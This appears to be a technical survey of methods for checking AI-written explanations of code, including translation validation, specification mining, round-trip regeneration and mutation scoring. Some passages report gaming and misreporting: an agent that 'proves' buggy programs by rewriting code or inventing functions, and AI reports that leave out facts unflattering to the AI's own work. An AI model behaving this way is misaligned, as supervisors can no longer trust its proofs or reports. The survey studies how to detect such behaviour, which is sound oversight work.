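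They show why this is needed with a loop that calculates one row of a fractal image, and a faster version of it. The original resets the variables x and y at the end of each pixel, while the faster version resets them at the start of the next. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered that the two are equivalent, but its plausible explanation included the false claim that x and y have the same values in both versions whenever the outer loop starts a pass. In one run, they are (0, 0) in the original and (5, 0) in the faster version at the start of the second pass.

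In the fixed format, each step names a fragment of each program and states what must be true before and after those fragments run. Software checks each step against the rules of the language and separately checks whether it provides what the next step needs. The preservation check fails when Opus's false claim is used as the invariant. When Opus wrote its argument in the format, it supplied an invariant with separate cases for before the first pixel, between pixels and after the last.

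Five models each judged whether the programs in 200 pairs were equivalent. When they answered in free prose, their verdicts were right 90.6% of the time, but the checker accepted only 56.4% of their first proofs. The acceptance rate rose to 79.7% after the researchers returned the checker's objections to the models. Every pair was equivalent, so a model could have earned a perfect score for verdicts by always answering "equivalent", but it had to give an argument to get a proof accepted.

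Wang and colleagues also asked the models to judge single steps from their own proofs. The models agreed with the solver on 98.8% of the steps, but most of the steps were true. The models accepted 27 of the 411 steps that the solver refuted.

The accepted proofs vary in strength. A model may leave a step as an assumption, which the solver tests by bounded model checking. On the 146 pairs where both GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna produced accepted proofs, such assumptions covered 6.6% of the program statements in Sol's proofs and 76.6% in Luna's. The solver also used fixed-size numbers, although the two languages allow integers of any size. The check could therefore miss a violation that needs more loop passes or larger numbers, especially in Luna's proofs. If a checker relies on assumptions like these, the supervisor should see the bounds next to the word "proved".

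## Comparing two programs by translation validation

A verifier needed a contract and loop invariants to prove the claims about `Max`. A checker can test some explanations without a contract, because they amount to a second program or to a claim that two programs behave alike. If an AI agent writes "I only tidied up the loop", the old code defines what the new code must do. Compiler researchers have worked on such comparisons since the 1990s, because a compiler must preserve what a program does when it translates the program into another language.

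### Checking each run of a compiler

Translation validation checks each translation a compiler produces, instead of proving that the compiler translates every program correctly. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998) proposed it in *Translation Validation*. They argued that proving a compiler correct is extremely complex and that the proof must be redone after every change to the compiler. In their method, an analyser compares the compiler's output with its input after every run. If the two correspond, the analyser writes a proof for a small independent checker to confirm. Otherwise, the analyser looks for a case in which they behave differently.

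The same reasoning applies to AI explanations. Nobody can prove that a language model always describes code correctly, and each new release would need a new proof, but a tool may be able to check each explanation. This is harder than checking a compiler's output, because an explanation usually starts as English and follows no fixed pattern. Pnueli and colleagues could automate their analyser only because they knew how their compiler arranged its output. They saw no chance of an algorithm that could find the required proof for every pair of programs.

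The test program was written in SIGNAL, a language for control systems. It reads a number, counts down to 1 and then reads the next number, so its output might be 3, 2, 1, 5, 4. One step in SIGNAL becomes several statements in C, and partway through those statements the C variables do not match the SIGNAL ones. The analyser therefore compares the programs only at an *observation point* near the end of each pass through the C loop. An explanation is also coarser than the code it describes, so a checker has to choose points at which a comparison makes sense.

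*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the idea to GCC, a C compiler that rewrites programs to make them faster. The validator compared each program before and after every rewriting step, without help from the compiler. Necula ran it while GCC compiled the Linux kernel and GCC itself. For some kinds of rewriting, it raised a false alarm in about 10% of functions. It also detected two known bugs in an older version of GCC, but one of the real alarms came with three false ones, for a 100-line program. A failed comparison should therefore count as "not decided" until someone finds an input on which the programs differ.

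### Refinement and simulation relations

Two programs are *equivalent* if they always give the same results for the same inputs. Compilers usually aim for a weaker relation, *refinement*, because, as Lopes and Regehr, in *Alive2 Part 1*, explain, they often change the meaning of code in ways that the language allows. A new program refines an old one if the old program permits everything that the new one can do:

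```
For every input I and output O:
  the new program can produce O from I  ⇒  the old program can produce O from I
```

Refinement suits explanations because explanations leave choices open. For example, a method might be explained as "returns a position where the largest element is stored". For [7, 3, 7], this explanation permits both 0 and 2. A left-to-right scan that switches only to strictly larger elements returns 0, and a right-to-left scan with the same rule returns 2. Both scans refine the explanation, although they are not equivalent. An explanation is true of any code that refines it, but it is not necessarily informative, since almost any code refines an explanation that permits almost anything.

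A validator can prove that two programs correspond by using a *simulation relation*, which lists pairs of matched points in the two programs and the conditions that link their variables at each pair. The relation is a loop invariant that covers both programs at once. The validator assumes the conditions at one pair, follows both programs to the next pair, and checks that the conditions hold there.

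Necula's example is a loop that stores g × i + 3 at position i of an array. The optimized program avoids the multiplication by keeping this value in a variable r, which starts at 3 and grows by g on every pass. The relation includes the equation r = g × i + 3. The proof that each pass preserves this equation doesn't require knowing what the loop is for. If the equation is true before a pass, it is still true afterwards, because r grows by g and i by 1, and r + g = g × (i + 1) + 3.

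It does require that writing to the array never overwrites g. Necula points out that this could be false, because the program does not check that i stays within the array. GCC and the validator both assume it anyway, so the validator cannot detect errors that result from this assumption.

### Matching two array scans

Suppose an AI agent replaces `Max` with a method that scans from right to left and writes, "This change does not alter behaviour."

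```dafny
method MaxReversed(a: array<int>) returns (p: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
{
  p := a[a.Length - 1];
  var j := 1;                              // elements seen so far
  while j < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= j <= a.Length
  {
    if a[a.Length - 1 - j] > p { p := a[a.Length - 1 - j]; }
    j := j + 1;
  }
}
```

The variables m in `Max` and p in `MaxReversed` are certain to be equal only at the end. On [3, 7, 5], for example, m starts at 3 and p at 5. The relation therefore can't require m to equal p throughout, and has to describe the elements each program has processed so far.

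| Point in `Max` | Point in `MaxReversed` | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Start | Both have the same non-empty array |
| Top of the loop | Top of the loop | i = j, m is the largest of the first i elements, and p is the largest of the last i |
| Return | Return | m = p |

When the loops begin, each method has read one element. Each pass reads one more element in both methods, so the middle row still holds. When the loops end, i equals the length of the array, so the first i elements and the last i elements are both the whole array. An array has only one largest value, so m = p.

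The middle row contains the invariant of `Max` and a mirror image of it, so the comparison has not saved any work. Comparing programs takes the least work when they pass through matching states. For example, if the agent had only changed `a[i] > m` to `a[i] >= m`, the relation could be that i and m have the same values in both versions. When `a[i]` equals m, the new version overwrites m with the value it already has, and in every other case the versions do the same thing. This proof doesn't require showing that either version computes a maximum.

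*VOC* (Zuck, Pnueli and colleagues, 2003) uses simulation relations for optimizations that keep a program's structure, and other methods for optimizations that change it, such as reordering a loop's iterations. For the reversed scan, such a method could use the fact that m ends up with the same value whether it is compared with x or y first. It would also have to account for the two scans starting from different elements.

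### Unrolling the loops

A tool can avoid the search for a relation by limiting the number of loop iterations it checks. *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) does this for LLVM, the system behind many compilers for C, C++, Rust and Swift. It takes a function before and after optimization and copies each loop body a fixed number of times, as in bounded model checking. It then uses Z3 to search for an input on which the new function does something the old one does not permit. If Z3 shows that no such input exists, the new function refines the old one within the bound.

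If both loops are unrolled enough to cover four passes, Z3 would check whether any array of one to five elements makes `Max` and `MaxReversed` return different values. It could show that none does without needing an invariant. The number of passes to cover depends on how the program was changed. Some optimizations combine 32 passes of a loop into one, and Lopes and colleagues then unroll the original loop at least 64 times so that the check covers two passes of the new one.

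On LLVM's own tests, Alive2 found 47 new bugs, 28 of which LLVM's developers had fixed by publication. Some came from disagreements about what LLVM's internal language means. Its English specification did not specify how one instruction treats a certain kind of undefined value, and different parts of the compiler implemented different interpretations. This caused errors in real programs, and the Alive2 team had to help the developers agree on a meaning. People who disagree about whether an explanation is correct could likewise be disagreeing about what the programming language means.

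Alive2 is also designed to raise no false alarms. It approximates features it does not support, and when an apparent bug depends on an approximation, it reports the unsupported feature instead. An explanation checker could do the same with calls to unfamiliar libraries, labelling the sentence "not decided" and naming the call.

### Explanations in the form of programs

An explanation written as pseudocode is close to a program. For example, "Start with the last element, go through the rest from right to left, and keep the larger value each time" describes `MaxReversed`. If an AI system gave this explanation for `Max`, the explanation would be wrong about the direction of the scan, but a checker that compared only returned values would accept it because the two methods always return the same number.

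The checker therefore has to decide what counts as observable. Necula's validator compares the order of function calls as well as the returned values. If both methods called a function to compare elements, then on [3, 7, 5] `Max` would start by comparing 7 with 3, and `MaxReversed` by comparing 7 with 5. The validator would treat the methods as different, which would be a false alarm for a supervisor who cares only about the maximum. But if the program processed a list of payments, the supervisor might need to know the order.

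An explanation can also be a small model, such as "the program waits for a number, counts down to 1 and waits again". The code should then refine the model. To check this, the checker needs a rule, which Pnueli and colleagues call a *refinement mapping*, that assigns a model state to each program state. In their example, the mapping treats the output as absent except at the observation point, so the model need not describe the C statements that run between observations.

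### Claims that a change preserves behaviour

The claim "This change does not alter behaviour" is easier to formalize than most, because the old code serves as the specification and nobody has to write a formula for what it does. The equivalence questions that Sistla and colleagues gave their agent were of this kind. Someone still has to choose what counts as behaviour. For example, a proof that both versions return the same values does not show that the new one is as fast.

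The claim may also hold only for some inputs. For example, starting `Max` with m = 0 and scanning from position 0 preserves the result only for arrays that contain a non-negative number. That may be acceptable if the array holds prices, but the supervisor should see the condition.

Refinement can be too weak for this sentence. In C, reading outside an array is *undefined behaviour*, which means the language permits any outcome, so a new version can do anything in that case and still refine the old one. Python raises an exception for an out-of-range index, and other code may rely on catching it, so removing the exception changes behaviour. Even full equivalence does not show that the new version is correct, since it could have the same bugs as the old one.

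Necula suggests that a compiler could output a simulation relation to explain how it had changed a program. An AI agent could do the same after rewriting code, and models have done something similar in the fixed format of Wang, Miltner and Chen. The checker would test every row of the relation, and a technically trained supervisor would see from a row such as "r always equals g × i + 3" why the change is safe.

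### Regenerating code from the explanation

If an explanation is not a program, a language model can write a program from it. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) had models describe a piece of code and then write new code from the description. It measured *round-trip correctness*, the share of attempts in which the new code passes the original's tests. The paper used this measure to rate models, but the same procedure can score a single explanation.

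The new code may match the original even if the explanation contributed little, because the model also sees the surrounding code and the function's name. To measure this effect, Allamanis and colleagues replaced the description with an empty comment, "TODO: Implement." On a set of short Python problems, Gemini Nano 2 succeeded 18.9% of the time with its descriptions and 15.2% with the empty comment. For DeepSeekCoder 33B, the figures were 40.2% and 9.8%. Given the name `Max` and an array of integers, a model would probably write code that returns the maximum even if the explanation were "processes the array". A checker should hide such names and count only the improvement over an empty comment.

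The rebuilt program can also match the original because the model that wrote the explanation and the model that read it use words the same way. An explanation might say that `Max` returns the "top" element, which a supervisor could take to mean the first one. If the model that wrote it uses "top" to mean "largest", a copy of that model will rebuild `Max` correctly, but this doesn't show that the supervisor would understand the explanation. Using a different model to rebuild the program would help only if that model did not share the habit. An explanation that repeats the code line by line in English would also score well. Allamanis and colleagues limited descriptions to 128 characters partly to prevent verbose models from gaining an advantage.

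Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. In one of their examples, a function remembers recent items and discounts the oldest one when its memory is full. A description explained how the counts change but omitted the condition that the memory must be full, so the new code failed. The description received the same score for this omission as it would have for making a false claim.

Longer files make the problem worse. In *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, Arman and Molybog (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe eleven files from SymPy, a Python algebra library, and then regenerate each file from its description. The regenerated files passed 32% of the original tests on average, and four passed none. Some descriptions left out an exact output string that a test required. In other cases the model wrote invalid code, and a single syntax error could stop every test from running because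 the rest of the library depends on these files.

Files with longer descriptions relative to their code did better, with a correlation of 0.88. These files also tended to be shorter, which probably made them easier to rebuild. The only file that passed every test had 48 lines of code and a description longer than the code itself, so a supervisor would not read any less by reading the description instead.

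Unit tests cover few inputs, so *SONAR* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) runs the original and regenerated functions on many automatically generated inputs and scores how often the outputs match, a technique called *differential fuzzing*. To test the score, two of the researchers judged which of two summaries of the same function was more correct. On the 84 pairs where they agreed, SONAR scored the better summary higher 96% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored the summaries directly, rated the better one higher 60% and 51% of the time. Ties counted as failures, which may partly explain the models' low figures. Ranking two summaries is also easier than deciding whether one is true, and SONAR's score falls for omissions as well as for false statements.

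The most useful result of a failed round trip is an input on which the two programs differ. The explanation is false if it specifies a different output for that input than the original code returns, and incomplete if it leaves the output open. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) also makes use of round-trip failures, deliberately going through vague descriptions of a program's purpose to produce altered copies of the program.

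### Translating the program into a verifier's language

Most of the proofs described so far depend on a verifier that supports the program's language, but such support is limited for Python and many other popular languages. In *Neuro-Formal Verification*, Lahiri (2026) uses an AI agent to produce Dafny translations of the program, a formal claim about it, and the documentation of any library functions it calls. The agent then looks for a proof, which Dafny checks.

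An agent that is trying to complete a proof may translate the program into something easier to verify. Lahiri's workflow therefore divides the job into stages. The agent must describe the library functions and the preconditions before it sees the claim, and it cannot change these descriptions later. Every line of the translated program must quote the Python line it came from or be labeled as an addition. While the agent corrects its translation, it sees syntax and type errors but not failed proofs. To refute a claim, the agent must propose an input and prove that the claim fails on that input.

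Lahiri tested the workflow on 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, with a median length of seven lines. Some of the claims were weak. For example, some required only that the output be as long as the input. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the workflow reached a verdict on 128 of the 206 programs, and 118 of those verdicts (92%) were right. When the model judged all 206 programs directly, 148 of its answers (72%) were right. Direct judging gave more right answers, but it gave no proofs to help a supervisor find the 58 wrong ones.

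Without the stages, an agent with access to Dafny "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. It had rewritten the code in 57% of the false proofs, restated the claim using library functions it had invented in 35%, and added an explicit assumption in 8%. An explanation checker that let the same agent translate the program and the claim and search for the proof in one step could be equally worthless, even if Dafny accepted every proof.

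The staged workflow reached eleven wrong verdicts when trying to prove and refute claims. Ten involved preconditions that were missing or too strict. In one case, the workflow refuted a correct program that computes 2ⁿ modulo p by setting p to −1, which the documentation had not ruled out.

The other wrong verdict concerned a function that should return the largest element of a list but returned that element plus 1. The claim was that it returns the same result as Python's built-in `max`. To define `max` in Dafny, the agent copied the loop from the buggy program, including the added 1. Dafny then correctly proved that the translated program matched the agent's definition.

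A proof about the Dafny version applies only to that version, because nobody has proved that it matches the Python program, its libraries and their documentation. Lahiri therefore does not call the result end-to-end verification. Translation validation could in principle connect the two programs, but it would need a formal semantics for the Python code. Tests can provide weaker evidence. Lahiri proposes testing the library definitions but did not do so in this experiment. Testing the copied definition of `max` on the list [3, 7, 5] would have exposed the error, since Python's `max` returns 7 and the copy returns 8.

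## Deriving statements from the code by specification mining

*Specification mining* derives an explanation from the program, whereas the checks described so far start with an explanation and compare it with the program. A tool collects candidate properties from the code or from recorded runs, a verifier discards those it can't prove, and a person or a language model writes the explanation from the rest. Every sentence about `Max` would then be based on a property the verifier had already proved.

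### Testing templates against recorded runs

The best-known early miner is Daikon, which Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues (2001) describe in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution*. It looks for patterns that were true on every recorded run:

1. Daikon adds code to the program that records the values of variables at certain points, such as the start and end of each procedure.
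2. The program runs on a set of test inputs.
3. Daikon fills in templates with the recorded variables. Examples are x ≤ y, z = ax + by + c, and "this array is in ascending order". It also treats some expressions as variables, including an array's length, sum, maximum and last element.
4. It drops a candidate as soon as one recorded value contradicts it.
5. It estimates how likely each remaining pattern would be by chance, and reports only the unlikely ones.

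For step 5, suppose x can take 200 values, including 0, but is never 0 in s recordings. If all values are equally likely, the probability of this is (1 − 1/200)ˢ. With 100 recordings that is about 61%, far above the 1% limit that Ernst and colleagues used, so Daikon would not report "x is never 0". It would need about 920 recordings to do so. Daikon uses this test only to decide whether a pattern is worth reporting, and a reported pattern can still be false.

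In one experiment, researchers ran a textbook array-summing program on 100 random arrays of 7 to 13 elements. From these runs, Daikon correctly reported that the result was the sum of the array. It also reported that the variable n equaled the array's length, which the program depends on but the textbook's specification omitted. However, it reported that n was always between 7 and 13, which was true only of the tests. That statement disappeared when the researchers used arrays with more varied lengths.

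### When every test array is sorted

Daikon could find the correct postcondition for `Max`, because it has a built-in expression for the maximum of an array. But if all the test arrays are sorted, like [1, 2, 3] and [2, 5, 9], the largest element is always the last one, so Daikon would also report that `Max` returns the last element. A verifier that assumes only a non-empty array can't prove this, and running `Max` on [3, 7, 5] refutes it, since the method returns 7 and the last element is 5.

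Daikon would also report that the array is sorted when the method starts. If someone adds this as a precondition, the verifier will prove that `Max` returns the last element. The explanation "Given a sorted array, returns its last element" is true of `Max`, but it would mislead readers about the method's purpose. Checking the method's body can't reveal that a precondition is too strict. The verifier can detect this only from a call that violates the precondition; otherwise, a person has to compare the precondition with the documentation.

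Nimmer and Ernst (2001), in *Static verification of dynamically detected program invariants*, found a similar coincidence when they passed Daikon's output to a verifier called ESC/Java. In a 30-line program that keeps track of groups of numbers, Daikon reported a precondition about the second-to-last element that was true only because the tests had never put that element in the last element's group. ESC/Java could not prove it. The verifier proved 80 of the 82 properties that its language could express, and the other two held only because of the choice of tests. It could not check another 62 properties because its language could not express them.

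### Learning the permitted order of calls

Daikon's properties concern values at one point in a program. Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002), in *Mining Specifications*, instead mined rules about the order in which programs call a library's functions. Their example is a server that communicates through *sockets*, the endpoints of network connections.

The tool first records every call with its arguments and result. It links calls that share a value, such as when `socket` returns the number 7 and `bind` then receives 7. From these links it extracts short sequences of related calls, and it replaces the specific numbers with standard names so that similar sequences match. A learning algorithm then builds a state machine that can produce the sequences, and a final step removes rarely used transitions. For the server, the resulting state machine describes a program that creates a socket, binds it,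 listens, accepts connections, reads and writes on each, closes each one, and finally closes the socket.

One path through the example server's code returns without closing the socket, which is a bug. If that path rarely runs, the tool can still learn the right rule from the other runs. A verifier that checked every path against that rule could then find the bug. The method relies on common behaviour being correct.

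That assumption failed in an experiment with programs for the X11 windowing system. Several programs broke the copy-and-paste rule that the researchers wanted to mine, and the tool could not learn it from all the programs together. An expert had to go through the recordings and add good ones to the training set one at a time. The tool accepted four of the 16 programs without the expert's help. Five programs turned out to break the rule, two because of bugs and three harmlessly.

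A rule mined from many programs can expose a mistake in one of them because most of the others follow the rule. A single new program written by an AI system provides no such majority for comparison, and if the same system wrote all the programs, most of them may contain the same mistakes.

### Language models propose and a verifier filters

Templates limit what a miner can find. *SpecGen* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Java method that searches an array for two numbers with a given sum. Daikon found only trivial postconditions, such as that the returned positions are not negative. So did Houdini, an older tool that fills in templates and uses a verifier to remove the false statements. SpecGen, which uses a language model, produced a contract that included the important facts that the two elements add up to the target and that no such pair exists if the method returns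 an empty array.

SpecGen asks GPT-3.5 to write a contract for the program and sends the verifier's error messages back to the model for up to ten rounds. If the contract still fails, SpecGen makes small changes to the failed formulas, such as replacing `<=` with `<` or "for all" with "there exists", and tries the variants until the verifier accepts what remains. Fifteen doctoral students rated SpecGen's contracts for 15 programs at 4.54 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.32 for both Daikon and Houdini and 4.83 for expert-written contracts. But the researchers chose programs that all three tools could handle, so these were easy cases.

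*Enchanting Program Specification Synthesis by Large Language Models using Static Analysis* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoSpec, which splits a C program into functions and loops and works upwards from the smallest parts. For a bubble sort, the language model first writes candidate specifications for the function that swaps two elements, then for the inner loop, the outer loop and the whole sort. In each round, a prover removes bad candidates before later ones can build on them.

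*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) tests the most accurate of these systems. The system sends Dafny code, with its comments and tests, to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and asks for a contract, loop invariants and any other hints that the proof needs. Dafny must also prove the expected result of each test from the contract alone. For `Max`, it might have to prove that the result for [3, 7, 5] is 7, which requires both the upper-bound claim and the membership claim. When a proof fails, the models get the error messages and try again. Finally, the system deletes every line that the proof doesn't need, which was 58% of the generated lines.

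| System | Programs | What counted as success | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSpec | 251 in C | Proved a property supplied in advance | 199 (79%) |
| SpecGen | 385 in Java | Produced a contract that the verifier accepted | 279 (72%) |
| Faria and colleagues | 110 in Dafny | Proved the contract and the test results | 108 (98%) |

AutoSpec succeeded with 247 of SpecGen's programs, Houdini with 98 and Daikon with 72. The success rates in the table are not directly comparable, because SpecGen's measure is the most lenient. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* that a program can satisfy a specification that also permits wrong programs. Faria and colleagues compared the 110 contracts with experts' versions by hand and found 106 logically equivalent.

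### Properties of the code, bugs included

A mined property that a verifier has proved is true of the code, provided the trusted base and the preconditions are correct. But it describes what the code does, which may differ from what anyone wanted it to do.

The faulty version of `Max` starts with m = 0, so it returns 0 for [−4, −2]. A verifier can prove that its result is never negative, that no element exceeds the result, and that the result is either 0 or an element. An explanation combining these facts would be "Returns the largest element, or 0 if every element is negative." This is accurate, and a careful reader would notice the problem, but nothing marks the behavior as an error. A checker given the sentence "returns its largest element" would have refuted it.

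One of the contracts that Faria and colleagues examined shows a milder form of this. The comment on a search method promised *an* index at which a value occurs. The generated contract promised the *first* such index, which was true because the code scanned from left to right. Anyone who relied on that contract could be wrong about the result if a later version scanned from right to left. The researchers caught the error with a test asserting that the search would return the first position. The test was meant to fail, so if Dafny could prove the assertion, the contract was too strong. The 106 matches are weak evidence about contracts for buggy code, because the programs in the study were correct and came with comments about the intended behaviour.

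To catch bugs, the properties have to be compared with an independent statement of what the user wants. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes translating the request and the code into specifications separately and then proving the two equivalent, but its experiments cover only the translation of code. *Viverra* (2026) describes a system that derives candidate properties from the user's request before writing the program in C. The system then annotates the program with the facts its verifier established, each labelled with the conditions and bound of the proof. In a user study, these annotations made the code easier for developers to validate.

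### Choosing among true statements

A short program has an enormous number of true properties. In *Quickly Detecting Relevant Program Invariants*, Ernst, Czeisler and colleagues (2000) ran Daikon on a 136-line program. It tested about 5.5 million candidates and reported 3,008, even after removing many that followed from others. For another program, it produced useless statements, such as that a true-or-false variable was always less than the first character of some text. The researchers removed many such statements by comparing only variables that interact somewhere in the code. They also noted that relevance depends on the reader's task, which no automatic tool can determine.

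Proving statements doesn't filter out trivial ones either, because they are often the easiest to prove. In *Beyond Correctness*, Jiang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) call a statement *attributable* if it depends on what the function does, beyond what its *interface* (the permitted inputs and the type of result) guarantees. Their system, DocAuth, writes documentation from proved properties of functions in ACL2, a theorem prover with its own programming language.

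One example is a function that encodes a list of characters. "The result is a list of characters" is true, but the declared result type already guarantees it. "Encoding an empty list gives an empty list" is more informative, because a function that always returned a one-character list would have the same interface and make the statement false. DocAuth looks for such a function. To show that none exists, it replaces the real function with a symbol for which ACL2 is given only the interface. If ACL2 can still prove the statement, the statement holds for every function with that interface.

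Three language models proposed some proved but non-attributable properties for about a third of the 150 functions. DocAuth's filter would remove similar statements about `Max`, such as "returns an integer". But it would keep "the result is at least as large as the first element", since a method with the same interface could return something smaller. The filter removes statements with no content, but picking the important ones from the rest requires another method.

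The choice of which facts to report can mislead readers even when every statement is true. For the faulty `Max`, an AI system could report only that no element exceeds the result and that the array does not change. Both statements are proved, but a reader could wrongly conclude from them that `Max` works. If the system that wrote the code also selects the facts, it can leave out whatever reflects badly on its work, as agents' reports often do. A fixed selection rule, or questions from the reader, would make such omissions harder.

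*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) describes a system that turns Python code into documentation with preconditions and postconditions, then asks the user questions about suspicious passages. The display opens only the relevant part, so the user has less to read. But if no question concerns the faulty part, the user may never open it.

### Putting proved properties into English

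The explanation still requires a translation, this time from formula to sentence, and the sentence can be wrong even when the formula has been proved. For example, the contract for the search method includes the property "if the index is not −1, the element at that index is x". A model might translate this as "returns an index where x occurs", which is false when x is absent.

DocAuth therefore translates each sentence back into a formal property and publishes the sentence only if ACL2 proves that property and the property is attributable. A second model later confirmed 94.7% of the published sentences as attributable, compared with 82.9% for a system that checked only truth. Jiang and colleagues found that rechecking the sentences accounted for most of this improvement, which implies that much of the loss had occurred in translating formulas into English. As with other back-translations,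 the model that reads the sentence should not see the original formula.

A bad sentence does less harm here than in a free explanation, because DocAuth can discard it and the proved property remains for a model to describe again. Daikon's properties might not need a model, since each template could have its own fixed English wording, though the result would be stiff.

### Which reader each route suits

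| Situation | Written from proved properties | Free explanation, checked afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI system misunderstands the code | The verifier should remove the false property | The sentence appears, marked as false |
| The code has a bug | The bug appears as normal behaviour or goes unmentioned | The code may contradict the explanation |
| The verifier can't prove a property | The property is missing | The sentence appears as "not decided" |
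| The reader wants purpose or design reasons | These are missing | These appear as "not checked" |

The third row matters most for difficult programs. The two programs that Faria and colleagues' system failed on, fast modular exponentiation and prime factorization, were complex, and their manual proofs needed several supporting lemmas. An explanation built only from proved properties would leave out the most for programs like these, and the reader would not see what was missing unless the tool also listed its failed candidates.

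Proved properties suit a programmer who has to use or change unfamiliar code, particularly old code with no reliable documentation. The programmer needs to know what the code does now, including behaviour that other programs may depend on. In one of the Daikon experiments, two programmers extending an undocumented 563-line program expected a loop to run on every call. A mined property showed that it might not, and when they investigated, they found an array error that had apparently gone unnoticed despite 5,542 tests.

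A supervisor deciding whether to approve an AI system's work is better off with an explanation the system writes freely, with each sentence checked, than with a list of proved facts. The explanation commits the system to a description of its own program, so a refuted sentence shows that the code or the description is wrong. A list of proved facts gives no such warning, and the supervisor would have to find the bug by comparing the list with what they had asked for.

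## Finding what a true explanation leaves out

Checking each sentence of an explanation can reveal errors only in what the AI system chose to write. Suppose it writes only that `Max` returns a number no element exceeds and does not change the array. Without the membership claim, this true explanation also fits the following method:

```dafny
method MaxPlusOne(a: array<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
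  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= r
  ensures a[..] == old(a[..])
{
  var m := Max(a);
  r := m + 1;
}
```

For [3, 7, 5], this method returns 8. A supervisor would probably still think the explanation describes the maximum, because programs rarely need a number that is merely large enough.

The omission also affects proofs about methods that call this one. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to point out that a verifier checks a caller using the contract of the method it calls, not its code. If the contract lacks the membership claim, the verifier can't prove anything about the caller that depends on the result being an element, even if the called method's code is correct.

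### Vacuous claims

A claim can also be true for a reason that makes it uninformative. Researchers in model checking, which verifies a system by examining its possible states, have studied such claims since the 1990s. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) gives the example "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which is vacuously true if the system never sends a request.

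Beer and colleagues showed how to detect vacuity in a limited class of temporal formulas, and Kupferman and Vardi extended the idea to a much richer logic. Their method tests whether every part of a claim affects its truth. For example, if the claim "every request is eventually followed by a grant" stays true when "eventually followed by a grant" is replaced with "false", the system never sends a request. If the claim is not vacuous, a tool can show a run in which a request occurs and is granted.

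The same test works on a contract. Suppose an AI system adds "Returns −1 for an empty array" to its explanation of `Max`. The formal claim is `a.Length == 0 ==> m == -1`, and Dafny proves it because the precondition rules out empty arrays. But Dafny also proves `a.Length == 0 ==> false`, so the proof doesn't depend on the value −1. `Max` has no code for that case, so the checker should label the sentence "vacuous" instead of "proved". A precondition that no input satisfies would make every claim vacuous, so the checker should also find at least one permitted input, such as [3].

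Some alarms will be unimportant. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless.

A vacuity check would not reveal the missing membership claim, because it tests only the claims that are present. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* describes *coverage estimation* as the other main way to question a successful verification. Coverage estimation examines which parts of the system matter to the result. One way to do this is to change the program and see whether the claims become false.

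### Mutation scores

Mutants are deliberately altered copies of a program, and the *mutation score* is the share of them that violate at least one claim. The table shows five mutants of `Max`, tested on two arrays.

| Mutant | Result for [3, 7, 5] | Result for [−4, −2] | Violated claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 to the result | 8 | −1 | Membership |
| Starts with m = 0 and scans from position 0 | 7 | 0 | Membership |
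| Keeps the smaller element | 3 | −4 | Upper bound |
| Skips the last element | 7 | −4 | Upper bound |
| Sorts the array and returns its last element | 7 | −2 | Unchanged |

The full explanation rejects all five mutants, so its score is 100%. Without the membership claim, the first two mutants survive and the score falls to 60%. A supervisor would learn more from a surviving mutant than from the percentage, so the checker could report, "This explanation would also be true of a method that returns 8 for [3, 7, 5]."

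A mutant that uses `>=` instead of `>` in the comparison always returns the same result as `Max`. No true claim about the result can rule it out, so it should not count towards the score.

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres and colleagues used a similar score to measure the strength of postconditions that language models wrote for 164 Python problems. Small edits to correct code might not resemble real mistakes, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write 200 solutions to each problem and kept the distinct ones that failed a test. They then added programs in which GPT-3.5 had deliberately made errors. The typical problem had 55 mutants.

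With the best prompt, GPT-4's correct postconditions rejected 85% of the mutants on average, and 81% of those with accidental errors. Claims about the result's type, such as "returns an integer", were the most common but rejected only 27% of mutants, while claims that the result equals a particular expression rejected 89%.

Asking GPT-4 to describe only one aspect of a function raised the share of correct postconditions from 63% to 77%, but lowered their average mutation score from 85% to 52%. GPT-4 is an old model, but the trade-off also applies to explanations, because a vague sentence is easier to get right than a precise one.

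The score also depends on the choice of mutants. If the table contained only its last three rows, the explanation without the membership claim would score 100%. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) compared mutants made by fixed rules with mutants written by a language model. In two of its settings, about a fifth of the postcondition sets that rejected every mutant of one kind accepted at least one mutant of the other kind.

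### Testing claims on wrong outputs

A checker can also alter the output directly, without creating a faulty program. Huang and colleagues run a method on an input, replace its output with a wrong one, and test whether the contract rejects the pair. In their version of the maximum example, the method returns −1 for an empty array.

| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Upper bound only, for non-empty arrays | Upper bound and membership |
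|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Accepts | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Accepts | Accepts |

The first contract scores 1/4 and the second 3/4. Both accept 99 as the result for the empty array, the first because its precondition excludes empty arrays and the second because it permits them but doesn't restrict the result.

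Huang and colleagues describe truth and completeness as opposite conditions on the same pairs of inputs and outputs:

```
True:      every pair the program can produce satisfies the claims
Complete:  every pair that satisfies the claims is one the program can produce
```

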